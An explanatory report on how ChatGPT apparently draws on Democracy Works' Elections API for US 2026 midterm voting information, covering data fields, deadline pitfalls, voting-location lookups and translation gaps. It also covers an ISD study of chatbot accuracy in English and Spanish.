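Democracy Works geocodes an address, converting it into a point on a map, and then finds the elections that apply there. It does not publish the intermediate steps, but the obvious method is to find every political area that contains the point and look for elections with those areas' codes. For example, a home in the city of Oswego, New York, is also in Oswego County, a school district and the state, and any of these could have an election coming up.

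The address search needs a street, city, state and ZIP code. A program that knows only the voter's state can request all of that state's elections, but the results will include contests in towns where the voter doesn't live. That is probably good enough for a question about the statewide registration deadline, but it would be a poor way to answer "When is my next election?"

### A request for one address

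The documentation uses 813 Howard Street in Oswego as its example address. To find the elections that apply there, a program sends an access key and these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| `addressStreet` | 813 Howard Street |
| `addressCity` | Oswego |
| `addressStateCode` | NY |
| `addressZip` | 13126 |
| `startDate` | 2026-10-20 |

The start date in this table is for someone asking on the day of OpenAI's update. Without a start date, the API returns past and upcoming elections in date order, so a program that takes the first result could give the voter deadlines from years ago.

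Two useful options are off by default. One adds written answers to common questions, such as how to vote by mail. The other adds candidates, contests and ballot measures from Ballotpedia. An integration limited to voting logistics could leave the second option off.

The documentation doesn't show the results for Howard Street. Its two sample election records are for a Wisconsin general election and a school tax election in Novato, California. The Wisconsin record includes these values:

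| Information returned | Fictional sample value |
|---|---|
| Online registration deadline | 1 February 2023, 5 p.m. |
| Mail registration deadline | 1 February 2023, 5 p.m., "postmarked" |
| In-person registration deadline | 17 February 2023, 5 p.m. |
| Registration at the polling place on Election Day | Yes |
| Early voting | 7 to 19 February 2023, varies |
| ID required from all voters | Yes, with a description of acceptable ID |
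| Last update | 1 February 2020 |

These values can't describe a real election, since the sample election is dated 3 November 2020, more than two years before its registration deadlines. But the sample shows how a program could go wrong by reading one field in isolation. A program that used only the in-person deadline of 17 February would tell an unregistered voter on 18 February that they were too late, even though the next field indicates that voters can still register at the polls.

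The early voting dates also need care, because "Varies" means the schedule depends on the location. A voter who turned up on 7 February might find their local site closed, so the program would need to include a warning about this or look up the local schedule.

A yes-or-no field can also be too simple for ID rules. In the Novato sample, the field for whether all voters need ID is "no", but according to the accompanying instructions, some first-time voters who registered by mail may have to show it. If a chatbot used only the field, someone in that group could leave their ID at home.

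The API also returns links to official pages, such as those for registering to vote, checking a registration and tracking a ballot. Voters can use these links to check an answer or complete the next step.

The time of the last update applies to the whole record, so a recent time doesn't show that anyone has just checked the registration deadline. A deadline set by law may stay the same all year, so it can still be correct even if the record hasn't been updated recently.

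### Postmarked and received deadlines

For mailed registration forms, the API returns a date and a field indicating whether the form must be postmarked or received by then. Pennsylvania, for example, required mailed forms to arrive by 19 October 2026. If a chatbot omitted this detail and told a resident to "mail your form by 19 October", the resident could post it on Saturday 17 October, have it arrive on Wednesday 21 October, and miss the deadline despite following the instructions. Pennsylvania had no later way to register, so the resident could not have voted in the midterms.

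The same wording would have been fine in Ohio, where a postmark by the deadline was enough. But if a chatbot wrongly said the form had to arrive by the deadline, an Ohioan with a completed form on the last day might not bother mailing it.

A program can request only the fields it wants, which makes responses smaller but creates another opportunity for this mistake. If a developer requested the date of the mail deadline but left out the postmark field, the response would not show which rule applied, and the model writing the answer might supply one from its training data.

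#### Ballot deadlines and empty fields

Mail ballots can have more than one deadline. Under the California guidance in the fictional Novato record, a mailed ballot must be postmarked by Election Day and reach the election office within seven days. Voters who use a drop box have until 8 p.m. on Election Day. The API has separate fields for the deadline to return a ballot by mail, the deadline to return it in person and the last day the office can receive it.

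In the Novato sample, however, all of these fields are empty. The deadlines appear only in the written answer about voting by mail, which the API returns only if the program requests it. Democracy Works describes this sample as the more realistic of the two. Real records for the midterms may well have been more complete, but a developer would be unwise to rely on the deadline fields alone.

An empty field does not mean "no" either. In the Novato record, the field for registration at the polling place on Election Day is empty, although California offers in-person registration that day, according to the record's written answer. A program that treated the empty field as "no" could turn away someone who could still register. Fields can also be empty because a translation is missing.

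#### Times and time zones

The sample deadlines include a time, such as 5 p.m., but no time zone. The time zone is in the state's authority record, which can hold a second one because some states span two. The omission is unlikely to confuse someone handing in a form at a local office, but it matters more for an online deadline, when a voter in the western part of such a state might have an hour less than they think.

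The first version of the API adds a placeholder time of midnight UTC to each date, and its documentation tells developers to remove it. A program that instead converted midnight UTC on 3 November to New York time would get the evening of 2 November and show Election Day as Monday. API Evangelist, a website that catalogues APIs, listed the first version as still available in its September 2026 profile of Democracy Works. The second version's samples use dates without times, and OpenAI, as a recent customer, most likely started with that version.

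### Guidance phases

An election can appear in the API before Democracy Works has published the deadlines for it, so each record has a guidance phase. An election is "expected" when it should take place but has no specific guidance yet. It becomes "active" when Democracy Works publishes the guidance, and "past" after the election date.

The documentation defines the fourth phase, "not currently expected", as covering elections that Democracy Works expects to happen but won't publish guidance for, which contradicts the name. The phase may be meant for elections outside the organisation's coverage, or the definition may contain a mistake. Either way, a program should not treat the label as proof that an election has been cancelled.

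Both sample elections are in the past, so the documentation doesn't show exactly what a program receives for an expected election. Presumably the record has a name, a date and an area, with empty fields where the deadlines will go. That would be enough to tell a voter that an election is coming, but the voter would have to ask again later or contact the election office for the registration deadline.

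Unlike the first version of the API, the second includes unfinished elections by default, and its documentation lists no option for filtering them by phase. If the API works as documented, customers now have to check for missing guidance themselves.

The danger is that a chatbot fills an empty field with a deadline from its training data and presents it alongside the supplied data. Democracy Works advises AI developers to have a chatbot decline to answer when no authoritative data are available. For almost any election question, it also advises having the chatbot ask for the voter's state first, because the right request nearly always depends on it.

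An active election can still lack polling place data. The Voting Information Project's *Election coverage* calendar says this data often arrives about two to four weeks before an election, a slightly wider window than the project's FAQ gives. Even a September launch might therefore have had few polling places to show at first.

### Looking up voting locations

The April 2026 developer documentation did not include a search for voting locations. The written answers in its sample records referred voters to their state's website instead. By June, Democracy Works was advertising a lookup that takes an address and returns Election Day polling places, early voting sites and ballot drop-off locations. The results include opening hours and may include map coordinates.

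API Evangelist's profile lists the lookup as a separate part of the API that also returns opening and closing dates. To answer "Where do I vote, and what should I bring?", a program would therefore probably need one request for the location and another for the ID rules.

About three-quarters of the locations that Democracy Works published in 2024 were Election Day polling places, and most of the rest were drop boxes.

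#### How an address leads to a polling place

Looking up a polling place requires a more precise location than looking up an election. Everyone in a county may have the same registration deadline, while neighbours on the same street may vote in different buildings. An approximate location is enough to find the deadline, but it could lead a voter to the wrong polling place.

Democracy Works doesn't explain how its lookup handles this, but it probably works the way Google's public documentation describes for the same voting locations. Most official files contain what Google calls street segments, each linking a range of addresses to a precinct and a polling place. One segment might cover the even numbers from 800 to 898 on Howard Street. 813 Howard Street would belong to a different segment, possibly with a different polling place.

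These ranges can include homes where nobody has registered, so a successful search is not evidence that the person asking is registered to vote. In states without an official file, Google's service finds only addresses with at least one registered voter. Someone who had just moved into a new building might get no result. Democracy Works' lookup could handle these cases differently, since it does its own matching.

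A voter can also enter the wrong address. Google's *Elections* documentation says that its lookup uses the voter's registered address, which may differ from where they live now. Someone who moved across town in September without updating their registration could enter their new address and get a real polling place where they aren't on the list. A chatbot could reduce this risk by asking for the voter's registered address.

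If voting locations aren't available yet, a program can provide official links instead. TurboVote does this, according to Democracy Works' *Making it Easier to Find Where to Vote in TurboVote* (2026). When it has locations, it shows them with directions in the voter's election guide. Before the June update, voters often had to go to another site and enter their address again.

### Live requests and bulk exports

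Customers can get data from the Elections API through live requests or bulk exports. With a live request, a program contacts Democracy Works when a voter asks a question and receives the data currently in the database. With a bulk export, the customer downloads files of election data in advance and searches its own copy.

With a bulk export, ChatGPT could answer even if Democracy Works' servers were overloaded on Election Day, and OpenAI wouldn't have to send voters' addresses to another organisation. But the exported copy would miss late changes, such as extended voting hours, until OpenAI downloaded a new file. A live request could return those changes as soon as Democracy Works entered them.

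The download links for bulk exports expire after an hour, which limits who can get the file but not how long a customer can use it. Democracy Works advises AI developers to make live requests when answering voters' questions, although customers can still arrange exports, according to its documentation.

Which method OpenAI uses is not public. The May announcements from Democracy Works and OpenAI don't settle the question, because the Elections API includes both methods. OpenAI could also combine them by storing state rules, which seldom change, and requesting polling places live.

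## From a voter's question to the answer in ChatGPT

Regardless of how OpenAI obtains the data, ChatGPT has to recognise a question about voting, work out where the voter lives, find the right record, present the information and add a link. OpenAI has described the beginning and end of this process in a few phrases and has published nothing about the middle.

| Step | OpenAI's public statements |
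|---|---|
| Recognising a voting question | Information appears "when people ask about those topics" |
| Learning the voter's state or address | None |
| Fetching the record | None on the method |
| Presenting the information | It comes "directly into ChatGPT" |
| Linking to a source | Responses include links to "official election sources" |

Screenshots, help pages and hands-on reports that might fill the gaps are hard to find. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, named Democracy Works as a source of "reliable information" in comments that WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported on Election Day, but he did not explain there how that information reaches an answer.

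The best guide to the missing steps is a manual that Democracy Works wrote for AI developers. The full version is 40 pages long and covers what a chatbot should tell voters, but not how to make it do so. OpenAI has not said whether it follows the manual, so the advice shows what Democracy Works considers good practice, which may differ from what ChatGPT does.

### Three kinds of partnership

In July 2026, Democracy Works described three ways AI companies use its data. Some platforms answer voters' questions directly. Others point voters to a trusted page, such as TurboVote. Hybrid platforms take dates and deadlines from the Elections API and send voters to a trusted page for the next step.

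Anthropic first planned to refer voters elsewhere, by showing a TurboVote banner when people using Claude.ai asked about registration, polling locations, election dates or ballot information. According to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), the banner was added to Claude's usual answer, and a sample included a warning that the model's own information might be outdated. A voter could therefore have read a wrong deadline from Claude next to a link to the right one. Anthropic later planned to use Democracy Works' information in the answers themselves, which would make Claude a hybrid that both refers voters elsewhere and answers with that information.

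Perplexity, an AI search company, seems to have come closer to answering directly. In November 2024 it opened an election hub that used data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press. Bernard reported in June 2026 that the hub was no longer active.

OpenAI's description best fits a direct answer, because the deadline or voting location appears in the chat and the links let users check it. In practice this differs little from a hybrid, because someone who learns the registration deadline from ChatGPT presumably still has to leave the chat and register on a state website.

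### Recognising a voting question

OpenAI could build this step in either of two common ways. It could run a classifier, a separate program that checks each message and switches the feature on when the message looks like a voting question. Or it could give ChatGPT's model a description of the election lookup and let the model determine when to run it, much as it does with web search.

A classifier that looks at one message at a time is simple to test, but it can miss questions that depend on the rest of the conversation. For example, someone discussing a move to Ohio might ask, "Am I too late to sort this out there?" Only the earlier messages show that "this" means voter registration. The model can read those messages, but it may still answer from its training without looking anything up.

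When the feature fails to trigger, ChatGPT can still answer from memory or web search. Voters may find this failure the hardest to notice, because the reply could look much like one based on supplied data.

Some questions need more than one source. If a voter asks when the polls close and who is running for sheriff, ChatGPT could answer the first part from the supplied data but would probably have to search the web for the second. Unless ChatGPT labels the source of each part, the voter might assume that Democracy Works checked both.

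It is also unclear whether the integration covers soldiers and other voters overseas. OpenAI said it was "live in the U.S.", which could refer to people who are in the country or to questions about American elections. Someone from Texas who asks from Germany about returning a ballot might get an answer from web search instead.

According to Democracy Works' *A New Resource for AI Developers*, the manual sorts likely questions into those a chatbot should answer from the Elections API, those it should refer to an outside source and those it should decline for safety reasons. For the first group, it also shows which API request to use. No list can include every wording, so Democracy Works also tells developers to take care when people mention elections without asking an explicit question. It recommends continued testing as the election approaches, because the questions will change.

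### Learning the voter's state or address

Democracy Works recommends that chatbots ask for at least the voter's state before answering. ChatGPT could skip that question if the state came up earlier in the chat, or it could guess from the approximate location of the user's internet connection. Guessing saves the voter a message, but the voter may be registered somewhere other than where they seem to be. A student from Pennsylvania at a college in Ohio may be registered in either state, and the two states had different rules for mailed registration forms.

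Information from earlier chats can mislead in the same way. If a user who once gave ChatGPT their address asks where their mother votes, a lookup with the saved address could return the wrong polling place.

A customer's software needs only the voter's state to look up most deadlines, but it normally has to send Democracy Works a street address to find the voter's assigned polling place.

OpenAI included voting locations in its October list of what the integration provides, so ChatGPT most likely asks for an address or uses one the voter has already typed. It could instead list all the early voting sites in a county, which would be enough where voters can choose any of them. It could also explain how to find a polling place and link to the state's lookup tool, although OpenAI's wording suggests it does more than that.

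#### What happens to the address

The announcements from OpenAI and Democracy Works don't cover how long either organisation keeps a voter's address or whether OpenAI shares it. An address typed into ChatGPT is part of the conversation, so OpenAI presumably stores it as long as the rest of the chat. If ChatGPT makes a live request for a polling place, the address also goes to Democracy Works, whose servers may log it.

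A voter's address alone may not be very sensitive, since many states already let campaigns and others get it from the registration rolls, but a chat history can connect it to the person's health, work or political opinions. OpenAI could send Democracy Works only the address, which is all the search requires, without the user's name or the rest of the chat. Voters who don't want to give ChatGPT their address can use their state's lookup tool.

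### Fetching the right record

Once ChatGPT's software has a state or address, it can request a record from Democracy Works or search a stored copy. It also has to choose the right election. Someone who asks in late October about "the election" almost certainly means the midterms, but their city may have a runoff in December with a later registration deadline. If the software picks the runoff, it gives the voter the runoff's deadline instead of the one for the midterms. ChatGPT could make this mistake easier to spot by including the election's name and date in every answer.

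In its manual, Democracy Works tells developers to favour live requests over stored responses and to decline to answer when no authoritative source has the data. OpenAI has not described what ChatGPT does when a request fails or returns an empty field. Declining would frustrate someone trying to vote that day. Searching the web would often be more helpful, but it could bring up outdated pages, and servers are most likely to be overloaded on Election Day, when voters have the least time to check. For a polling place, a link to the state's lookup tool seems the safest fallback. Democracy Works similarly recommends that AI products that cannot use its data yet link to TurboVote.

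### Presenting the answer

ChatGPT could show the information in a panel or in ordinary text. In a panel, software copies the date or address into a fixed layout, as a weather app does with a forecast, so the model cannot change it. In ordinary text, the model receives the record along with the voter's question and writes the answer.

OpenAI's statements fit both designs. The word "display", which OpenAI used in May, sounds slightly more like a panel, while "responses also include links" sounds more like text. Stoll wrote before the launch that ChatGPT "will do similarly" to Claude, which was going to use a visual banner. But Stoll's article cites Anthropic for the banner and gives no source for the claim about ChatGPT, so that claim is weak evidence.

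ChatGPT seems more likely to show the voting information as text, perhaps with a panel beside it, than in a panel alone, because the integration is said to work "across languages". Democracy Works' *AI Developers* advertises voting guidance in English and Spanish, and the model could translate that guidance into other languages as it writes.

The choice matters because a model can mislead voters without changing any facts. For one address, the Elections API can return an Election Day polling place, several early voting sites and a ballot drop box. If ChatGPT summarised these as "places to vote near you", one voter might go on 3 November to an early voting site that had closed the previous weekend, and another might arrive at the drop box without a ballot.

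Leaving something out can be just as harmful. Democracy Works gives the example of a user who asks what they need to do to vote, gets an answer that doesn't mention ID, and may assume they don't need any. It also warns against simple answers to questions that only seem simple, such as the voting age. Some states let 17-year-olds vote in certain elections, so a chatbot that says only "18" could turn away an eligible voter. Democracy Works advises chatbots to mention that exceptions exist, even when they can't list them all.

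A panel avoids rewording errors but is less flexible. It can show that the polls close at 8 p.m., but not whether someone who finishes work at 7:30 in the next county is likely to get there in time.

#### The advice against paraphrasing

In the abridged manual, Democracy Works tells developers not to use generative AI to paraphrase or summarise information from the API, because the result could be misleading or incorrect. But it also discourages them from returning raw data without context, unless the data directly answer the question. It recommends using generative AI and the API together, with the API "providing facts and sources for the response".

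A sensible reading is that the model can explain how a rule applies to the voter but should not change the rule itself. For instance, ChatGPT could write, "You haven't registered yet, so this is the deadline you need." Software could then insert the deadline exactly as Democracy Works supplied it, including whether the form must arrive by that date.

This advice may be out of date. Sahana Srinivasan developed it as a product fellow at Democracy Works in 2023 and 2024, and models have become much more accurate since then. In July 2026, Democracy Works wrote that it had released an updated manual that year but did not list the changes.

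A strict ban on rewording would be hard to reconcile with the integration OpenAI describes, because translating a rule means rewording it. Democracy Works' July article also mentions helping technology platforms to "access, interpret, and deliver" election information. The word "interpret" suggests that Democracy Works now gives the models more freedom, but one word is weak evidence.

### Linking to official sources

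If every answer now includes an official link, the integration addresses States United's complaint that chatbots too rarely directed voters to official websites.

A voter can confirm a polling place in a minute if the answer links to the state's lookup tool, but a link to the secretary of state's home page leaves them to find the tool themselves. Having software copy the link from the record is safer than having the model write it, since models sometimes produce plausible web addresses that don't exist. Democracy Works tells developers to test for such addresses and to check that each source is relevant.

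Democracy Works cites research showing that people rarely click source links after reading an AI summary in search results. Even when ChatGPT provides a good link, many voters will probably act on the answer as written.

In *Protecting Voters in the Era of Generative AI*, Democracy Works also says it wants chatbots to link to its page about the data, where voters can see the source and report mistakes. OpenAI mentioned only official election sources, so ChatGPT may not credit Democracy Works. In that case, a voter who found a wrong address might not know whom to tell. Researchers would also have trouble distinguishing answers based on Democracy Works' data from those based on a web search.

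### A polling place that moves the week before the election

Suppose on Wednesday 28 October 2026, a roof leak forces a county to move a polling place from a school gym to a fire station. The county posts a notice on its website that afternoon. On Friday it updates the state's lookup tool and sends the new address to the Voting Information Project, and Democracy Works publishes the change that evening. On Monday, a voter who lives nearby asks ChatGPT where to vote the next day.

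| Route | Likely answer on Monday | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | The gym, an invented location or advice to contact the county | The model's training ended before the move |
| Answer from web search | The fire station, or a link to the state's lookup tool | ChatGPT finds an older page that lists the gym |
| Referral | A link that leads to the state's lookup tool | The voter doesn't follow it |
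| Answer from supplied data | The fire station, with an official link | ChatGPT uses a copy of the data from before the change |

ChatGPT could name the fire station from memory only by luck, but it has a reasonable chance with web search if it finds the county's notice. The notice may identify the precinct only by number, though, and ChatGPT would have to match that number to the voter's address. In States United's winter tests, ChatGPT usually mentioned a state website when asked about the closest polling place, so it might well do the same here. The voter would then have to enter their address in the lookup tool.

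A referral is as accurate as the state's tool, but it leaves more work for the voter.

Supplied data offered the quickest correct answer on Monday. On Thursday, the county's notice was the only public record of the move, so the Elections API would still have returned the gym, while a web search could have found the fire station. ChatGPT could reduce the risk of giving an outdated location by also searching for recent notices and telling the voter if the sources disagreed.

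#### Errors that supplied data prevent

Supplied data should prevent most invented addresses, because each address comes from a record that an election office helped to create. It should also prevent many outdated answers if the county reports changes and ChatGPT uses a recent copy. On 26 October, Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that leading AI platforms were still giving voters outdated facts about voting and candidates. The analysis covered seven AI products, including ChatGPT, but did not test the integration.

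Democracy Works' chief executive, Luis Lozada, told States United that using the Elections API reduces the risk that a chatbot will repeat information manipulated by a malicious source. For example, someone could publish a fake notice that the fire station had closed. ChatGPT could still repeat the notice if it combined the supplied data with a web search, so it would need to favour official websites when looking for late changes.

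#### Errors that remain

The voter in this example could still get a wrong or unhelpful answer after Democracy Works has recorded the move.

| Error | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Wrong location | ChatGPT uses the voter's work address and names another precinct's polling place |
| Wrong election | ChatGPT gives the location for a city runoff in December |
| Faulty rewording | ChatGPT names the fire station but describes a nearby drop box as a second place to vote |
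| Feature not triggering | The voter asks, "Is the gym still on for tomorrow?" and ChatGPT looks up the gym's opening hours |

An audit of Democracy Works' records would not reveal any of these errors, because the fire station's address is correct throughout. To find them, researchers would have to ask ChatGPT realistic questions, using addresses in many precincts, and compare its answers with the election offices' answers.

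Voters can avoid some of the risk by asking a specific question. For example, "Where do I vote on 3 November if I'm registered at 813 Howard Street, Oswego, New York?" gives ChatGPT the election and the registered address, and makes it fairly clear that the question is about voting. A specific question doesn't prevent faulty rewording, so it is still worth opening the official link before setting out.

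## Which languages the integration serves

OpenAI has not published a list of the languages in which ChatGPT gives voters Democracy Works' information. In October, OpenAI wrote only that the integration was live "across languages". It probably meant every language ChatGPT can write, since it noted in its May announcement that people already ask about voting "in their preferred languages". But "across languages" could also describe a feature that worked only in English and Spanish.

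Democracy Works offers text in only those two languages. A voter who asks in Vietnamese is therefore probably reading a machine translation, unless OpenAI gets translated guidance from somewhere else.

### English and Spanish in the Elections API

A program chooses a language by adding a short code to its request. In April 2026, Democracy Works' documentation listed only four codes: `en` and `en-US` for English, and `es` and `es-US` for Spanish.

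Only some fields in a record support translation. If a program requests Spanish and one of those fields has no Spanish text, the API returns an empty value instead of the English. A request for a state's ID instructions in Spanish could therefore return nothing, and a chatbot might then leave out the ID rule.

The program would be safer if it also requested the English text and had the model translate whatever is missing. A Spanish answer could then combine Spanish sentences from Democracy Works with the model's translations, and the voter couldn't tell them apart. Democracy Works does not report how often Spanish text is missing.

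### Translating voting rules

In Chinese, Vietnamese or Tagalog, the model most likely receives the English record and translates all of it, despite the manual's advice against paraphrase.

Dates, opening hours, phone numbers and web links should remain accurate in translation, since software can copy them unchanged. But the answer should spell out the month in dates, because a Vietnamese reader may take "11/3" to mean 11 March. Street addresses should stay in English, since the voter has to match them to a map or a street sign.

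Rules with exceptions are easier to get wrong, and the documentation's fictional record for Alabama has several in one field. In that record, voters need photo ID, but an Alabama driver's license is accepted if it expired no more than 60 days earlier. Someone without ID can cast a provisional ballot, which counts only if they take ID to the board of registrars by 5 p.m. on the Friday after the election. They can cast a regular ballot instead if two election officials recognise them and sign a sworn statement.

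A fluent translation could still lose the difference between the two kinds of ballot. If the model described a provisional ballot only as a ballot for people without ID, the voter might go home thinking they had finished, and the board would reject the ballot on Friday.

Translating legal terms causes a different problem. According to the same record, some people in jail can vote by mail if they have no conviction for a felony "involving moral turpitude", a legal category that covers only certain crimes. A literal translation would mean little to most readers, and a simpler one such as "serious crime" could discourage an eligible voter.

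Even a correct translation may differ from the wording the county prints on its ballots and envelopes. ChatGPT could give the English term next to the translated one to help the voter recognise it at the polling place.

### The ISD study

The most detailed evidence on voting answers in a second language comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, its researchers asked six AI models about the same topics in English and Spanish. The questions covered Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah.

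For each state, the researchers asked every model 15 ordinary voter questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions based on disputed or false claims. This produced 2,400 responses, 1,800 of them to ordinary questions. They turned on web search, set the location to the relevant state and asked each question in a new conversation.

#### How ISD graded the answers

The researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. A language model compared the responses with these answers and flagged possible faults. Seven analysts then graded the responses.

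Analysts failed an answer as incomplete, even when everything it stated was correct, if a voter following it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. They marked an answer outdated if it presented an old rule or date as current, and inaccurate if it contradicted the official answer or invented a requirement.

| Grade for ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
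| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | About 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The 27 percent is what remains after subtracting the other two Spanish figures, so it may include a few refusals to answer.

Analysts regraded a sample of 300 responses to check consistency. They also reviewed the English and Spanish answers side by side for the 25 questions with the widest differences between the two languages. ISD gives no agreement rate for either check.

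#### English results

ChatGPT's model at the time, GPT-5.5, did best in both languages.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89.3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | About 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | About 50% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

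GPT-5.5 still made mistakes that could keep someone's vote from being counted. Every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mail-ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. Their answers allowed five business days after the election, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. After the November midterms, a voter relying on the old rule would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November, two days after the real one.

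In at least one language, all six models also gave the outdated answer that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A court ruled out such rejections in 2025. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November.

The Arizona and Pennsylvania rules had both changed recently, and older pages about them were presumably still online. Democracy Works' researchers track such changes, so their data could prevent this kind of error if it covers the rule in question.

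How a voter asked also affected what the models left out. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but if the number is missing, election workers can check the signature instead. When the question was about that number, 10 of 12 answers explained this alternative. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained what happens without it.

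#### The gap between English and Spanish

Incomplete answers account for about 64 percent of the fall in Spanish. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, or longer, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of ID or the option of a provisional ballot.

One of the largest gaps between Spanish and English answers was on a basic question, whether someone can vote by mail. In Spanish, 42 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 77 percent in English. Literal translation made some answers worse by blurring the difference between terms such as "voting location" and "county election office". A voter who confused those two could go to an office that wasn't accepting voters.

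Differences between the English and Spanish questions may explain some of the gap. The English version for Michigan also asked whether voters must request a mail ballot before every election, but the Spanish version asked only whether they could vote by mail. The Spanish version of Arizona's signature question left out the word "mail". If analysts graded both versions against the same official answer, it was harder for the Spanish responses to match it. But such differences would have to be common to explain a gap of 16 percentage points.

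For GPT-5.5, the fall from 89.3 to 82 percent is a difference of 11 answers out of 150. A difference that small could be partly chance, but probably not entirely, because the other five models also did worse in Spanish.

Answers without sources were especially poor. About a third were complete overall, but fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. ISD suggests that the models probably hadn't searched the web for these answers. If the integration fails to trigger on a Spanish question and ChatGPT doesn't search either, the voter gets the weakest kind of answer in the study.

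The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of English responses and 89 percent of Spanish ones, which ISD attributes to extensive news coverage and fact-checking. But about one in six Spanish responses to these questions had no links that readers could use to check them, compared with about 3 percent in English.

#### Limits of the study

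ISD asked each question once per model and language. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so small differences between them may not appear in a repeat test. ISD also chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or election controversies, where outdated answers are more likely, so the national error rate may well be lower.

They reached every model except Muse Spark through a developer interface, so ChatGPT's users may have seen different answers.

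The study's largest limit is that the researchers collected the answers in June, months before OpenAI said the integration was live, although ISD didn't publish them until 3 September. The results therefore show how large the Spanish gap was without supplied data, but not whether Democracy Works' Spanish text has narrowed it. That text could help with omissions because it includes exceptions that a model might not look for, but the model can still leave them out when it writes the answer.

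#### Other tests in Spanish

An earlier test also found a smaller gap for OpenAI's models. Before the 2024 election, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that most of the models tested did worse in Spanish, but that GPT-4 and Gemini each had fairly similar accuracy in English and Spanish. Gemini's large drop in 2026 suggests that a good result for one version of a model may not carry over to the next.

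The October 2026 analysis that Gardner reported also found significant gaps between English and Spanish. It covered 151,872 answers but focused on 63 closely contested races and included questions about candidates, so its results are a less direct guide to voting logistics than ISD's.

### Languages that election offices must provide

Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires many election offices to translate voting information. It covers certain states, counties and towns with enough citizens who speak Spanish or an Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native language and have limited English. It doesn't require OpenAI or Democracy Works to translate anything.

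Under the Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, a county is covered for a language group if it passes two tests. First, the group's voting-age citizens with limited English must number more than 10,000 or make up more than 5 percent of the county's voting-age citizens. Second, the share of those limited-English citizens who didn't finish fifth grade must be higher than the national rate. A whole state can qualify only through the 5 percent threshold. A separate rule covers counties that contain part of an American Indian or Alaska Native area where a language group passes similar tests.

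The U.S. Code's *Title 52 Voting and Elections* requires an election office covered by Section 203 to offer its notices, forms, instructions, assistance and ballots in the minority group's language whenever it provides them in English.

The Census Bureau repeats the calculation every five years. The list it published on 8 December 2021 still applied for the midterms. It includes three whole states and 331 counties, cities and towns, about 4 percent of those the bureau assessed. The California Secretary of State expected the next list in December 2026.

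The table's totals for Spanish, American Indian and Alaska Native languages come from Advancing Justice - AAJC's *Civil Rights Organizations Applaud Timely Release by Acting Census Director* (2021). The figures for the Asian language groups are counts from the official list in the Federal Register (2021).

| Language group | Where election offices must provide it | Text in the Elections API |
|---|---|---|
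| Spanish | California, Florida and Texas statewide; 232 local jurisdictions in 26 states | Yes |
| Chinese | 19 local jurisdictions | No |
| Vietnamese | 12 | No |
| Filipino | 10 | No |
| Korean | 4 | No |
| Asian Indian | 3 | No |
| Cambodian | 2 | No |
| Bangladeshi | 2 | No |
| Hmong | 1 | No |
| American Indian languages | 94 | No |
| Alaska Native languages | 12 | No |

Some jurisdictions appear in several rows. Los Angeles County has the most languages, with six: Spanish, Cambodian, Chinese, Filipino, Korean and Vietnamese.

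Democracy Works' choice of Spanish makes sense by population. The Census Bureau (2021) counted 24.2 million voting-age citizens from the relevant groups in the 331 jurisdictions, including 20.4 million Hispanic citizens (84 percent), 3.6 million Asian citizens, and about 237,000 American Indian or Alaska Native citizens. These figures include people who speak English well, so far fewer would need a translation.

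For the other languages, the election office's own text may be the best source for ChatGPT to use. A Korean speaker in Los Angeles County could get the deadline from ChatGPT and follow a link to the county's Korean instructions. OpenAI has not said whether its official links lead to pages in the voter's language, and a link to an English page would do little to help someone check a Korean answer.

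#### Voters outside Section 203

The same Korean speaker would have no federal right to Korean materials in Dallas County, Texas, where the list includes only Spanish and Vietnamese. The law does not cover speakers of some other languages, wherever they live. Common Cause's *Coalition Letter to SoS re Section 14201 Language Determinations* (2025) gives Arabic, Amharic and Farsi as examples.

States can go further. California requires counties to post translated copies of the ballot in precincts where at least 3 percent of voting-age residents belong to one language minority and need help with English. The coalition asked the state to apply that threshold to all languages and to require Arabic in Fresno County.

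ChatGPT could be most useful to voters whose election office offers nothing in their language. These voters are also the least able to catch its mistakes, because they may have no official translation to compare with the answer. It would be sensible for ChatGPT to give them the election office's phone number as well as a link, so that a relative or interpreter could call.

### Tests in languages other than Spanish

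Published tests of chatbots' answers about US voting rules in Chinese, Vietnamese, Tagalog or Arabic are hard to find. ISD's researchers expect gaps like the Spanish one in other languages, but they didn't test any.

The nearest comparison is a May 2024 test by Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that promotes democracy. It asked chatbots five questions in ten EU languages about the European Parliament elections, including how to register from abroad and how to vote by mail. According to Nordot, the researchers concluded that the chatbots were spreading election disinformation. Three of the four chatbots (two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot) used OpenAI's models. But those models are now old and the questions concerned European rules, so the test is weak evidence about the integration.

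Performance probably varies a good deal between languages. Models learn from far more text in Chinese than in Navajo or Yup'ik, so a model that writes good Chinese could still explain a provisional ballot poorly in the other two.

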